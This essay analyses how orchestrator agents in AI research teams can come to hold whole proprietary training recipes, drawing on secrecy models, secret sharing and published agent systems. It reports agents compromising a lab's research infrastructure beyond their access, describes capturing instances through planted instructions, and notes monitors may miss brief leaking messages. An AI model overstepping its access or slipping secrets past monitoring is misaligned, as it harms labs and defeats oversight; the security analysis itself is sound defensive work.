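# Orchestrator Agents and the Exposure of Complete Research Recipes

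## AI agents in research and the secrets they handle

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it open files, run programs and send messages. It can work for hours with little supervision. AI companies now use agents for a good deal of their own research, including research on how to train the next model. Agents often work in teams, with one agent dividing a project among the others and combining their results. Some of the methods they develop are secrets worth a great deal of money. A company can limit what a single agent could reveal by showing most of the team only a small part of the project, but some person or system still has to combine the results.

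### How a team of agents works

A trained model is, physically, a large file of numbers, its weights. Running the model means loading those numbers onto chips and feeding in text, and a company can run thousands of copies of one model at once. Each running copy is an *instance*. The text in front of it while it works is its *context*: the instructions it started with, the files it has opened, the messages that have reached it, the output of every program it has run. Two instances of the same model share their weights and can have entirely different contexts. An instance "knows" a training setting, in the sense that matters for secrecy, if the setting stands in its context or in a file it has permission to open. (If a company has trained the model on its own internal documents, the weights may carry a secret to every instance alike, and dividing the work among instances does nothing about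 that.)

Suppose a laboratory wants a better way to train a small language model. A researcher gives the job to one AI instance, the *orchestrator*, which breaks it into tasks. One *worker*, a separate instance with its own context, trains several small models on different mixtures of web pages, code and books and compares them. Another worker tests schedules for the learning rate, the number that sets how far each training step changes the weights. A third looks for the best way to remove duplicate pages from the data. Each worker sees its own instructions and runs, and sends back a *handoff*, a report of what it found, when it finishes. The orchestrator reads all the handoffs. If the best learning-rate schedule was tested on a data mixture that turned out to be worse than another, the orchestrator orders another round with the best mixture. Then it writes the instructions for the full training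 run.

Those instructions are a *recipe*, meaning the methods, the settings and the dependencies between them that together let someone reproduce the result. The data mixture and the schedule are each a *component* of the recipe. The recipe includes dependencies because a schedule that works well with one mixture may do badly with another.

A laboratory can also separate the orchestrator's two jobs. Any agent that divides work is a *planner*, even if it also does other things. The *integrator* is the agent, person or ordinary program that merges the results.

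### What the secrets are

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the US policy research organisation RAND, studied how a developer could keep knowledge of this kind from leaking. They drew on a literature scan and on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts in AI and security. They define *algorithmic insights*, the knowledge to be protected, as new techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems materially better, for instance more capable, more efficient or easier to deploy. The term covers both an idea and its working implementation. It excludes weights, raw datasets and computing power. It also excludes public knowledge such as backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, unless a company has packaged that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

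They sort insights into three categories by the stage at which each applies. Pretraining and training-time insights help build the base model. These include an architecture such as the transformer, a training algorithm, a finding about how performance grows with scale, and a method of cleaning data. All three workers in the example are looking for this kind of insight. Post-training insights improve an existing base model, often at low cost. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model further using people's judgements of its answers. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model run faster or answer better. They include quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, and the scaffolding software that turns a model into an agent.

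Large sums are at stake because better methods substitute for hardware. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues translate into roughly a threefold efficiency gain each year.

Weights are valuable too, but a company can keep them on a few secured servers and monitor access. An insight is often spread across several places. A thief could get the learning-rate schedule in the example from a few lines in a configuration file, a paragraph in a worker's handoff, perhaps a chat message, or the researcher who asked for it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights could leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of somebody's screen.

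How hard an insight is to protect depends, in their account, on four properties. The most obvious is size. A tuning trick fits into a couple of sentences, while a custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much for anyone to memorize. The second is access, since an insight that many engineers need for their daily work could leak through any of them. The third is the insight's medium and location, which determine which attacks could reach it. Code could be stolen in a break-in, while tacit knowledge could be drawn out in a friendly chat at a conference. The last is observability, or how much an outsider can infer from the finished product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, whereas competitors could easily notice and copy the concept of a reasoning model.

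An insight's value to a thief also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily the insight carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is the time before somebody else finds the same thing or progress makes it obsolete, which can be weeks or years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's value and its size, so a valuable insight can be small and easy to steal. Participants in their workshop said that the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer, is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

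A pipeline's size also protects it less when an AI instance holds it. A person cannot recite tens of thousands of lines from memory, but an instance with permission to read the files can copy them exactly and quickly.

A stolen insight also stays useful longer than stolen weights. Weights give the thief one working model immediately, while an insight gives them nothing to run at first but can be applied to every model they train afterward. To use it, the thief must have chips, data and engineers, or know a buyer who does. The need for engineers may be shrinking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes results on CORE-Bench, a test that gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the findings. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the test fifteen months later. Rerunning a published study is much easier than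 training a frontier model from stolen notes, so this result only suggests that a complete recipe is becoming more useful to people with modest expertise.

### How much of the research agents now do

This matters for agents because they do more than fix typos in code. The best public figures on their share of the work are self-reported by two companies and measure different things.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. The paper includes an index of the share of AI research and development that AI carries out. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person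 supervises, and the index weights tasks by human working time. The 26% therefore measures Claude's share of the work by time, not its share of the ideas or progress.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, described how the company built the index. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into a tree whose finest level has 378 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned a level of automation. Having a model grade its own contribution is a weakness that could bias the result in either direction. On the same scale, AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work, and none of the work ran fully autonomously. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*,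 a Reuters story, reported that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents finish tasks delegated to them by researchers without further human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the improvement may come from people learning what to delegate. The task lengths are also estimates. Success rates varied widely by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that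 serves models to users.

The 26% and 46% figures therefore don't show that OpenAI has automated more, because a laboratory could have a high success rate on a small part of its work or a low one on nearly all of it.

The volume of agent work is easier to measure but is a weaker indicator of quality. The Rundown AI reports that in October OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and that more than two thirds of researchers had daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) shows that such counts include subagents, which are started by other agents, so delegation between agents is already part of ordinary research there.

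It is less clear how much agents direct the research. In the September report, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, and maintained that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. In many projects, then, the integrator is presumably still a researcher using several agents. But while staff whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. An agent that helps find an insight has it in its context from the start.

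### Why a laboratory might divide the knowledge

Laboratories already take some trouble to keep research secrets from people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. Some of these details were hard even to describe without revealing them.

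Companies usually address this problem by restricting who knows what. A *compartment* is a body of information open only to people authorised to see it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who set out five levels of security for insights, make compartments their central principle. They want to reduce the number of places where insights are held and the number of staff with complete knowledge. Extending this rule to AI instances is a further step, and the case for it rests on the risks of theft, accident and misuse by the agent itself.

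An attacker could steal a recipe through a single instance. *Capture* means gaining control of an instance or a view of its context. The attacker might plant instructions in a web page or code library that the instance reads, or steal a password to the system that logs what instances do. The attacker can then take whatever the instance holds at that moment. If the instance is the worker testing learning-rate schedules, the attacker gets some of those schedules.

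Secrets can leak without an attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count employees letting something slip in casual conversation or a conference talk among the major risks. An agent could similarly paste a configuration file into a public bug report, type a confidential setting into a web search, or include background in a worker's instructions that the worker doesn't need. Anthropic could redact METR's text before publication, but nobody reads every message that 30,000 agents send. Giving each instance only the secrets it needs limits what it can leak.

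An agent may also misuse the information without any outsider's involvement. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with significant extra restrictions. OpenAI's account of the episode does not mention the theft of a training method, but it does establish that agents at a leading laboratory got into systems they were supposed to leave alone. Laboratories therefore have reason to ask what such an agent would have known. Monitoring reduces the danger but does not remove it. Anthropic screens every action its agents take and, according to KSL, blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or over 20,000 actions. Such screening probably works better against an obviously dangerous command than against a short message containing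 one revealing number.

Dividing knowledge among instances only helps if the project's other access controls are sound. A worker assigned one component can still see the others if it can open the shared folder that holds them. Limiting what agents see also does little if every researcher on the project knows the full recipe and can repeat it to outsiders. Restrictions also reduce productivity, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the tension between security and productivity to be sharper for insights than for weights, because everybody uses insights in their daily work.

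Still, dividing the information seems to hinder the workers in the example very little. The instance that tests learning-rate schedules can do most of its job without being told why the laboratory wants them or how another worker is removing duplicates. But the orchestrator receives all the handoffs and has to make them fit together, so it may see the complete recipe even if each worker sees only a small part.

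## What it means for one agent to hold the full recipe

An orchestrator might have every setting of a recipe in its context window, might have read them all earlier and kept only a summary, or might have permission to open the files but never have done so. A laboratory estimating how much one agent could reveal has to count these cases separately, because an attacker would need a different method to exploit each one.

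To make counting easier, this section uses an invented recipe with 12 equally weighted components, three in each of four areas: data, architecture, optimisation (the learning-rate schedule and related settings) and post-training. The *exposure* of an instance is the share of the 12 components that it holds or can open. An instance, person or file store with all 12 is a *full holder*.

### Four kinds of exposure

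*Context exposure* is the share of the recipe currently in an instance's context. A worker that has just chosen a learning-rate schedule, and knows nothing else about the project, has a context exposure of 1/12. An attacker who sees its context once learns only that component.

*Lifetime exposure* is the share the instance has read at any time since it started. It can be larger than context exposure, because the software around an agent often replaces older text with a summary when the context runs out of space. Suppose an orchestrator read three handoffs about data on Monday, and by Thursday its context contains only a note that the data work is finished. Its context exposure for data has fallen to zero, but its lifetime exposure is still 3/12. The difference matters if the laboratory logs everything its agents read, because a thief who steals the log gets Monday's handoffs too.

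*Permission exposure* is the share of the recipe that the instance could open. If the worker with the schedule can open a shared folder with all 12 final settings, its permission exposure is 12/12, however little it has read. An attacker who controls the worker can tell it to open the folder, while one who can only watch the worker gains nothing from the folder. Laboratories can easily underestimate permissions, since blocking an instance from the code does little if it can still search the documentation.

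*Weight exposure* is the share of the recipe already contained in the model's weights, for instance from training on internal documents. It is the same for every instance of the model, and the laboratory can lower it only by leaving the documents out of training or using another model. It is also the hardest kind to measure, because nobody can tell from the weights which documents a model could reproduce, so testers have to question the model and examine its answers.

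A model's weights can also reveal part of its recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that someone with access to the weights may be able to work out some of the innovations that went into the model. That helps a thief who has copied them, but an ordinary instance cannot inspect its own weights.

An instance may also work out a component that it has never read. In an example from Denning and Schlorer, an engineering department with one female professor publishes the total salary of all its professors and the total for the men, so anyone can subtract to find her salary. Similarly, a worker that knows a data mixture is 60% web pages, 25% code and the rest books can work out the share of books. A count of the components an instance has read is therefore a minimum for how many it knows.

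### Exposure, failure and control

A single point of exposure is an instance, person or store whose capture would give away the whole recipe. A single point of failure is a part whose loss would stop the project. A single point of control decides what everyone else does. An ordinary orchestrator is all three, but a project can also separate them. A server that logs every message between agents exposes the recipe, but it doesn't direct the agents, and the research can continue if it breaks. A program that starts jobs in a fixed order could stop the project by crashing, even if it contains no part of the recipe. A manager who approves experiments based on their cost has a good deal of control but may know none of the settings.

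The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one problem can make another worse. A laboratory worried about crashes might run a backup orchestrator that receives a copy of every handoff. The project would then survive the loss of either orchestrator, but an attacker would have two targets that each held the full recipe. The cryptographer Adi Shamir described the same trade-off for secret keys in his 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret*. He pointed out that a company that keeps a key in one well-guarded place can lose it through a computer breakdown or a sudden death, while a company that keeps copies in several places gives a thief more chances to steal it.

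An orchestrator that never reads a handoff can still expose the recipe if it can tell workers where to send their results. An attacker who captures the orchestrator could order the workers to send it all 12 components. A laboratory that keeps the recipe out of an orchestrator's context therefore also has to limit the orders the orchestrator can give.

### When a collection is more sensitive than its parts

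Governments faced a similar difficulty long before AI agents existed. In the study of classified information, the *aggregation problem* is that a collection can be more sensitive than any item in it. *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, gives the traditional example of an intelligence agency's telephone book. Each entry is unclassified, but the agency classifies the whole book, perhaps because it would show how many people work in each department. The survey also describes a communications network with some circuits out of order. Knowing about one or two outages is of little use to an attacker, but a full list might show that the network temporarily depends on a single link.

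In both examples the sensitivity comes from having many items of the same sort, which Ashby and colleagues call *cardinal aggregation*. It can also come from linking items of different sorts (*data association*). A list of employees and a list of salaries may each be harmless, but a list of who earns what is sensitive. A recipe is sensitive for both reasons. Twelve components are worth more than three, and part of their value lies in knowing which learning-rate schedule goes with which data mixture.

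A fairly simple way to protect sensitive links is to store them apart from the items they connect and restrict access to them more tightly. A company can put its clients in one table, its projects in another, and the list that matches them in a third that few people can open. A laboratory could do the same with the schedules and mixtures it has tested. But the restricted table would contain much of what an orchestrator produces when it merges the handoffs, so some person, agent or program would still have to fill it in.

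Ashby and colleagues found no general remedy for cardinal aggregation. One workaround they describe is to divide 1,000 items into ten blocks of 100. If any collection of more than 300 items would be sensitive, each user may open at most three blocks, even if they have a legitimate need for something in a fourth. Another is to give users ready-made views of the database that show only a few items at a time. But ordinary views don't track what a user has already seen, so a patient user can collect everything through many small requests. A view therefore limits context exposure but not lifetime exposure. An orchestrator that reads one handoff a day can collect everything in the same way, even if it has no bad intentions.

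Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, argued that harmless pieces can't add up to a secret. Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, a US Department of Energy site, compared a secret to a picture cut into puzzle pieces. Whoever wants to hide the picture has to hold back at least one key piece, because an adversary who can get them all can assemble them without help. He also argued that releasing an unclassified item does zero damage, and that any number of zeros adds up to zero. This assumes that damage adds up item by item, which is the point in dispute. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), by contrast, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that would itself qualify as secret and that the separate items don't reveal.

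This disagreement matters less for recipes than it might seem. Quist's rule covers compilations whose compiler adds nothing of substance, such as a map of land ownership copied from public records. He puts compilations that need expert selection in a separate category. He also cites the trade-secret rule that a unique combination of publicly known parts can be a secret if it gives a competitive advantage. An orchestrator that compares results and picks the ones that work together makes that kind of combination. A laboratory's components are also usually secret already.

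The puzzle argument suggests that a laboratory might not need to hide most of a recipe from its orchestrator if it could withhold a few key components. Ashby and colleagues describe a method, developed by Lin, for choosing them. Suppose that four combinations of items are sensitive: A, B and C; A, C and F; D, F, Y and Z; and E, F, G and H. Restricting only A and F breaks up all four. But somebody has to know in advance which combinations are dangerous, and researchers often learn which components matter only near the end of a project.

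### Restricting access by what someone has read

One response to the patient user is to make access depend on past reading. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) gives a mathematical form to a rule of this kind from the financial industry, that an analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans must not advise its competitor. All files about one company form a *dataset*, and all datasets of competing companies form a *conflict of interest class*. A new analyst may open anything. Once she has opened the files of Oil Company A, she may keep reading them and may also open those of Bank A, which is in a different class, but the system must refuse her the files of Oil Company B. If she had started with Oil Company B, the system would have to refuse her the files of Oil Company A.

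More exactly, the system keeps a table with a row for each *subject*, here an analyst, and a column for each file, and marks every file the subject has opened. Let *x* stand for a file's conflict class and *y* for its dataset. A subject may open a new file *r* only if, for every file *c* already marked in that subject's row,

*x*(*c*) ≠ *x*(*r*) or *y*(*c*) = *y*(*r*).

A subject may read a new file only if, for each file it has already read, the new file is in the same dataset or a different conflict class. Brewer and Nash prove that a subject can therefore read at most one dataset in each class, and that a class with 12 datasets needs at least 12 subjects if every dataset is to be read.

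The table records who has already read what, which a list of permissions leaves out. Brewer and Nash imagine a manager who wants an analyst to take over a sick colleague's files. The analyst's current permissions don't show whether he has already read a competitor's files. A laboratory has the same problem when it gives an old instance a new task.

Brewer and Nash wrote about people, but their rule is easy to apply to AI instances. If the 12 components are put into one conflict class, each as its own dataset, a worker that needs only the learning-rate schedule can still do its job. But once the orchestrator opens its first handoff, the system must refuse it the other 11, so it cannot integrate anything.

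A laboratory could loosen the rule by making each area a separate dataset within one class. Four instances could then cover the whole recipe by reading 3 of the 12 components each, but none could match a schedule to a data mixture. The laboratory could instead put data and architecture in one class, and optimisation and post-training in another. An instance could then read one area from each class, or 6 components. If it read data and optimisation, it could match the schedule to the data mixture but not also to the architecture. If every area had its own class, the orchestrator could read all 12 components, and the wall would no longer restrict it.

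An orchestrator has to write as well as read, and Brewer and Nash restrict both. Suppose one analyst has access to Oil Company A and Bank A, and another to Oil Company B and Bank A. The first could copy Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's files, where the second could read them. To prevent this, Brewer and Nash let a subject write to a dataset only if it cannot read confidential information in any other. An orchestrator that had read about both data and optimisation could then write to neither dataset, so it could not send either group of workers instructions for another round. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, called the original write permission very restricted and proposed a modified version. Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024), in *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, pointed out that a subject can also lose write access it once had.

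As an exception, everyone may read *sanitised* information, which somebody has disguised so that readers cannot tell which company it concerns. Brewer and Nash assume that such disguises work and do not address the problem of inference. A sanitised handoff would have to hide the setting itself, for instance by reporting only a test score, and an orchestrator may not be able to decide what to try next from a score alone.

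It is also unclear what should count as a subject when the readers are AI instances. Brewer and Nash insist on counting people rather than pairs of a person and a program, since otherwise an analyst could read about both oil companies by using two programs. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, objected that the model is too restrictive in practice because it treats users and subjects as the same. If every AI instance counts as a new subject, an orchestrator can start 12 helpers, have each read one component, and collect their reports. The entire team may read only one component if all instances of a model count as one subject. A sensible version would probably count each instance separately but treat receiving a message as reading its contents, so that whatever the helpers send is recorded in the orchestrator's row. The rule would then stop the orchestrator from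 reading the second report.

### Why a recipe does not split like a key

Some secrets can be split so that a person with one part learns nothing about the whole. Shamir starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock secret documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. This would take 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir instead proposes a (*k*, *n*) *threshold scheme*, in which a dealer turns a secret into *n* numbers, called shares. Any *k* shares are enough to recover the secret, while *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it.

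Suppose that the secret is 5, and that any two of three people should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 7, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 7. The dealer picks a slope at random, in this case 3, and draws the line

*y* = 5 + 3*x* (modulo 7).

The three people receive the values of *y* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3. These are 8, 11 and 14, or 1, 4 and 0 modulo 7. The secret is the value at *x* = 0. If the first two people pool their shares, they see that *y* rises from 1 to 4 in one step, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from *x* = 1 gives 1 − 3 = −2, which equals 5 modulo 7.

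The first person alone knows only that the line has the value 1 at *x* = 1. For every possible secret, exactly one slope fits that share:

| Possible secret | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope that fits | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Because the dealer chose the slope at random, all seven secrets are still equally likely, so the share's owner has learned nothing about the secret. For higher thresholds, Shamir replaces the line with a polynomial curve of degree *k* − 1 and uses a prime larger than both the secret and the number of shares.

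A fragment of research is informative by itself, unlike a share in Shamir's scheme, which reveals nothing about the secret unless it is combined with enough others to reach the threshold. A handoff reporting that one schedule beat five others on a certain data mixture reveals a whole component. It also hints at the mixture, and the size of the test models may hint at the architecture. Somebody with six of the 12 components therefore has half the recipe and a head start on the rest.

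A laboratory can't avoid this by splitting its research into shares at the outset, because the dealer has to know the secret before dividing it and nobody knows the recipe yet. A worker also needs to see a learning-rate schedule to test it with ordinary training software, and a share of it looks like a random number.

Secret sharing is more useful once the recipe exists. The laboratory can encrypt the file and divide the key among several staff members, perhaps replacing the shares periodically so that a thief cannot combine old ones with new ones. But anyone who uses the recipe must reassemble the key and open the file. Shamir describes a company in which three executives must insert their cards into a device before it can sign a cheque. The device builds a temporary copy of the signing key and destroys it after signing. Signing a cheque takes only a moment, but an orchestrator may need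 the components for as long as the research lasts.

### The risk from a single orchestrator

To estimate the risk, suppose that the 12-component project lasts four periods. In each period, the workers finish one area and the orchestrator reads the three handoffs, so its exposure grows from 3/12 in the first period to 12/12 in the fourth. Nothing drops out of its context, it can open only what it has already read, and the weights contain none of the recipe. Every instance has a 1% chance of capture in each period, independent of other instances and earlier periods. An attacker who captures an instance stays until it ends.

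An attacker who captures the orchestrator in any period then gets the full recipe, because one who arrives early can simply wait. The orchestrator has a 99% chance of getting through each period safely, so the chance of losing the full recipe is

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.039, or about 3.9%.

The result depends heavily on whether the attacker can keep access. If an attacker could see the context only once, at the end of a period, only a capture in the last period would yield all 12 components, and the chance of that would be 1%. The result also depends on how long the orchestrator exists. Over 40 periods, an attacker who keeps access would have about a 33% chance of getting all 12 components.

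The 1% figure is arbitrary, and the equal weights are a simplification. In a real recipe, one component may carry most of the value, while others may be close to public knowledge. The damage also need not grow in proportion to the number of components lost. Motro, Marks and Jajodia observed in *Aggregation in Relational Databases* (1994) that releasing a limited part of a body of information often poses no risk, while releasing a large enough part might. A thief with 11 components could perhaps find the last one by experiment, which would make losing 11 almost as bad as losing all 12. A competitor that already has excellent data may want only the three optimisation components.

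Assuming that captures are independent is more dangerous, especially in comparisons with teams that divide the recipe. The workers may be instances of the same model running in the same software, so a planted instruction that works on one will probably work on others, and one stolen administrator's password might open every context. If 12 workers each held one component for one period, and each had an independent 1% chance of being captured, an attacker would get all 12 with probability 0.01¹², or one in a trillion trillion, which is too low to believe. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shared failure that exposed all 12 would account for practically the whole risk.

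The orchestrator's chance of capture probably differs from a worker's. The orchestrator reads messages from the whole team, any of which could carry a planted instruction, and an attacker who understands the project will target it first. On the other hand, a laboratory can guard one orchestrator much more closely than thousands of workers.

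## The argument that an orchestrator must know the whole

An orchestrator that reads every handoff finishes the project with all 12 components, so an attacker needs to capture only that one instance. A laboratory could avoid this if the orchestrator could do its work while reading less. The argument that it can't runs as follows:

1. Dividing research well requires knowing the goal and how the parts depend on each other.
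2. Choosing the next experiment requires reading the results of earlier ones.
3. Merging the results requires knowing how the parts fit together.
4. The goal, the dependencies and the results together are the recipe.

Therefore an agent that divides the work, chooses the experiments and merges the results is a full holder.

People who build such teams often assume something similar. In *OMNI-LEAK*, a study of orchestrators that handle business data, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) write that only the orchestrator has a complete view of the system. But an orchestrator can know which agents exist without knowing what each has found. Descriptions of actual research systems are better evidence, because some list what each agent reads. The designers of these systems mainly wanted good results rather than secrecy, so an agent may get more information than it needs.

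### Dividing the work

Google's Co-Scientist, a team of agents that proposes scientific hypotheses, assigns planning and merging to different agents. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) includes pseudocode that shows what passes between them.

A scientist types in a research goal, such as finding existing drugs that might work against a type of leukaemia. The *supervisor*, or planner, turns the goal into a structured plan with preferences and constraints and saves it in shared memory. It then has a generation agent produce some first hypotheses. When an agent finishes a task, the supervisor checks the result's type and the hypothesis's ID number. It sends each new hypothesis for review and, once the review is finished, enters the hypothesis in a tournament, where a ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and adjusts their ratings.

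When no tasks are waiting, the supervisor decides what to do from summary statistics, including how many hypotheses still need a review, how far the tournament has progressed, and whether new ideas are doing better than improved versions of old ones. If the hypotheses have stopped improving, it assigns an evolution agent to rework the best of them.

In the pseudocode, the supervisor does all this without reading any hypotheses, so its context exposure could be little more than the goal. Its permission exposure may be much higher, because nothing in the pseudocode limits access to the shared memory.

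The supervisor can work this way because every hypothesis goes through the same steps, in an order the designers fixed in advance. It divides the work by procedure, so it doesn't need to know how one hypothesis relates to another. Other research is harder to divide this way. *Clarus* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating research agents, allows fixed rules for planning simple tasks but notes that complex ones may need a language model to work out the subtasks and their dependencies.

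The laboratory in the earlier example has a complex task because the best learning-rate schedule depends on the data mixture. Somebody could turn that dependency into a rule, such as "retest the schedule whenever the mixture changes", but only after discovering it. The first premise therefore holds for research whose dependencies are still unknown, but it is too strong for routine work.

Even a supervisor with little to decide may need some background. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes Station, an environment where an agent must publish a paper before it can become supervisor, so that it is familiar with the task. The supervisor reviews the other agents' proposals and meets with them regularly, but may not run experiments or suggest research directions. When it starts the job, it has already read the material that went into its own paper.

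### Choosing the next experiment

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2025) describes a system that wrote a machine-learning paper good enough to pass peer review at a workshop. An *experiment manager* takes each project through four stages: building a working prototype, tuning settings such as the learning rate, running the main experiments, and doing ablations, which test how much each part of the method matters.

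Within a stage, the experiments form a tree. Each node holds a written plan for one experiment, the code, any error message, the running time, the performance figures, the plots and other models' comments. A language model chooses which successful experiment to develop further based on the performance figures, how the training went and the quality of the plots. At the end of a stage, the manager uses a language model to pick the best node, and the next stage starts from that node and its code. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), who describe the system in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, kept the same basic cycle but used a newer model to write the code.

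Whoever picks the best experiment has to know how each one was done to tell whether their scores are comparable. According to *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, codepointer's blog post about how the software works, the system's instructions to the model for picking the best node include a warning not to trust validation loss too much. Validation loss measures a model's errors on data it did not train on. Two experiments may have had different objectives or training details, in which case their losses don't measure the same thing.

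Other systems avoid this problem by testing every candidate in the same way. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) compares ten systems, including AIRA₂, which works on machine-learning engineering tasks. AIRA₂ keeps a database of earlier solutions and their scores. Ordinary software picks one at random for each worker to improve, with higher-ranked solutions more likely to be chosen. About 15% of the time, it picks two for the worker to combine. The worker ends after submitting its new solution, which the software then scores on data the worker never saw.

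No part of AIRA₂ has to read the earlier methods to choose what to try next, so the second premise is false as a general rule. But this doesn't make the secret much safer, because each worker receives a complete solution. If the 12-component recipe were developed this way, the software that chose the experiments would need only scores, but every worker would start with some version of all 12 components. AIRA₂ usually runs eight workers at once. If each has the 1% chance of capture assumed earlier, the chance that an attacker captures at least one in a given period is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%, compared with 1% for a single orchestrator.

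The Automated Alignment Researcher, another system in Akhbari's comparison, has no orchestrator. Nine instances of Claude work in parallel, each starting from a different one-line suggestion, and post their findings in a forum. The software copies the entire forum to every instance. Its developers found that an agent browsing all the posts came across findings that a keyword search would have missed. This is a problem for a laboratory that wants to show each agent only what it requests, because an agent may not know which findings to request.

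### Merging the results

Co-Scientist's integrator is the *meta-review agent*, which reads far more than the supervisor does. From time to time it summarises the recurring strengths and weaknesses in all the reviews and tournament debate transcripts. The system adds this summary to the other agents' instructions. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a search for drugs against the nerve disease ALS, in which 90% of reviews mention that a candidate has trouble getting from the blood into the brain. The summary makes sure that every later review covers this problem.

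When the search ends, the meta-review agent fetches the ten best hypotheses and writes an overview for the scientist, with the main research directions, the reasons for them and some suggested experiments. An attacker who captured this agent would get the best ideas and most of the arguments for and against them, whereas one who captured the supervisor might get only the goal and some statistics. Even the meta-review agent doesn't have a finished recipe, because human experts choose which hypotheses to test and the laboratory results come later.

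According to codepointer, no central agent runs the whole process in The AI Scientist-v2. A program calls the models in a fixed order, and different models do the experiments, the plotting and the writing. The closest thing to an integrator is the model that writes the paper, which still needs a broad view because it has to explain how the results support one another. Its instructions include the research idea, summaries of the experiments, the code that produced the plots and descriptions of the figures, and it would be hard to give it much less.

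The plotting model, by contrast, combines results without seeing them. The software removes the performance figures from the summaries and gives the model only the locations of the data files. The model then writes a script that loads the numbers when it runs. This is meant to stop the model from making up or altering data, but the same method could keep secret numbers out of an agent's context. It works because drawing a graph from a file is mechanical, as is much of what compilers and automatic tests do when they combine software. But whoever decides what the graph means for the next experiment has to see it.

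The most recent systems arrange these jobs differently. *Colombo* (2026) describes a system for mathematical research on optimisation in which one agent, the orchestrator, does all of them. It keeps track of the target, the possible approaches, the results so far and whatever still needs proof. It also sets tasks for the other agents, interprets their results and combines the compatible parts. If one agent refutes a conjecture, the orchestrator may have to change or abandon an approach, which it could hardly do without knowing what the conjecture was for. This system is the strongest example in support of the argument, although its orchestrator leads only one group of agents on one assignment, which may be part of a larger project.

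*RSI-Master* (2026) describes a more divided system in which agents try to improve AI models. A main agent sets up workers and reviewers but runs no experiments itself. All the experiments go into a shared store, but what an agent may read there depends on its role, and a reviewer sees only the experiments of the workers assigned to it. The main agent could still learn a lot from the reports it receives, depending on how detailed they are.

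### A planner that doesn't know the purpose

A laboratory might try to keep an orchestrator from understanding what it is working on. It could tell the orchestrator only to "raise this score" from a starting value of 60, without saying that the score comes from a programming test or that the laboratory is preparing a new coding model, but the orchestrator would still read the handoffs.

The orchestrator can do much of its ordinary work, such as comparing results, repeating an experiment whose result might have been luck, giving more computing time to a promising worker and trying combinations of the best changes. But it may not think to ask for more code in the training data, which would be obvious if it knew about the programming test. It also can't weigh the score against other things the laboratory wants. A change that adds two points but doubles the cost of running the model might be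 excellent for a research demonstration and useless for a cheap product.

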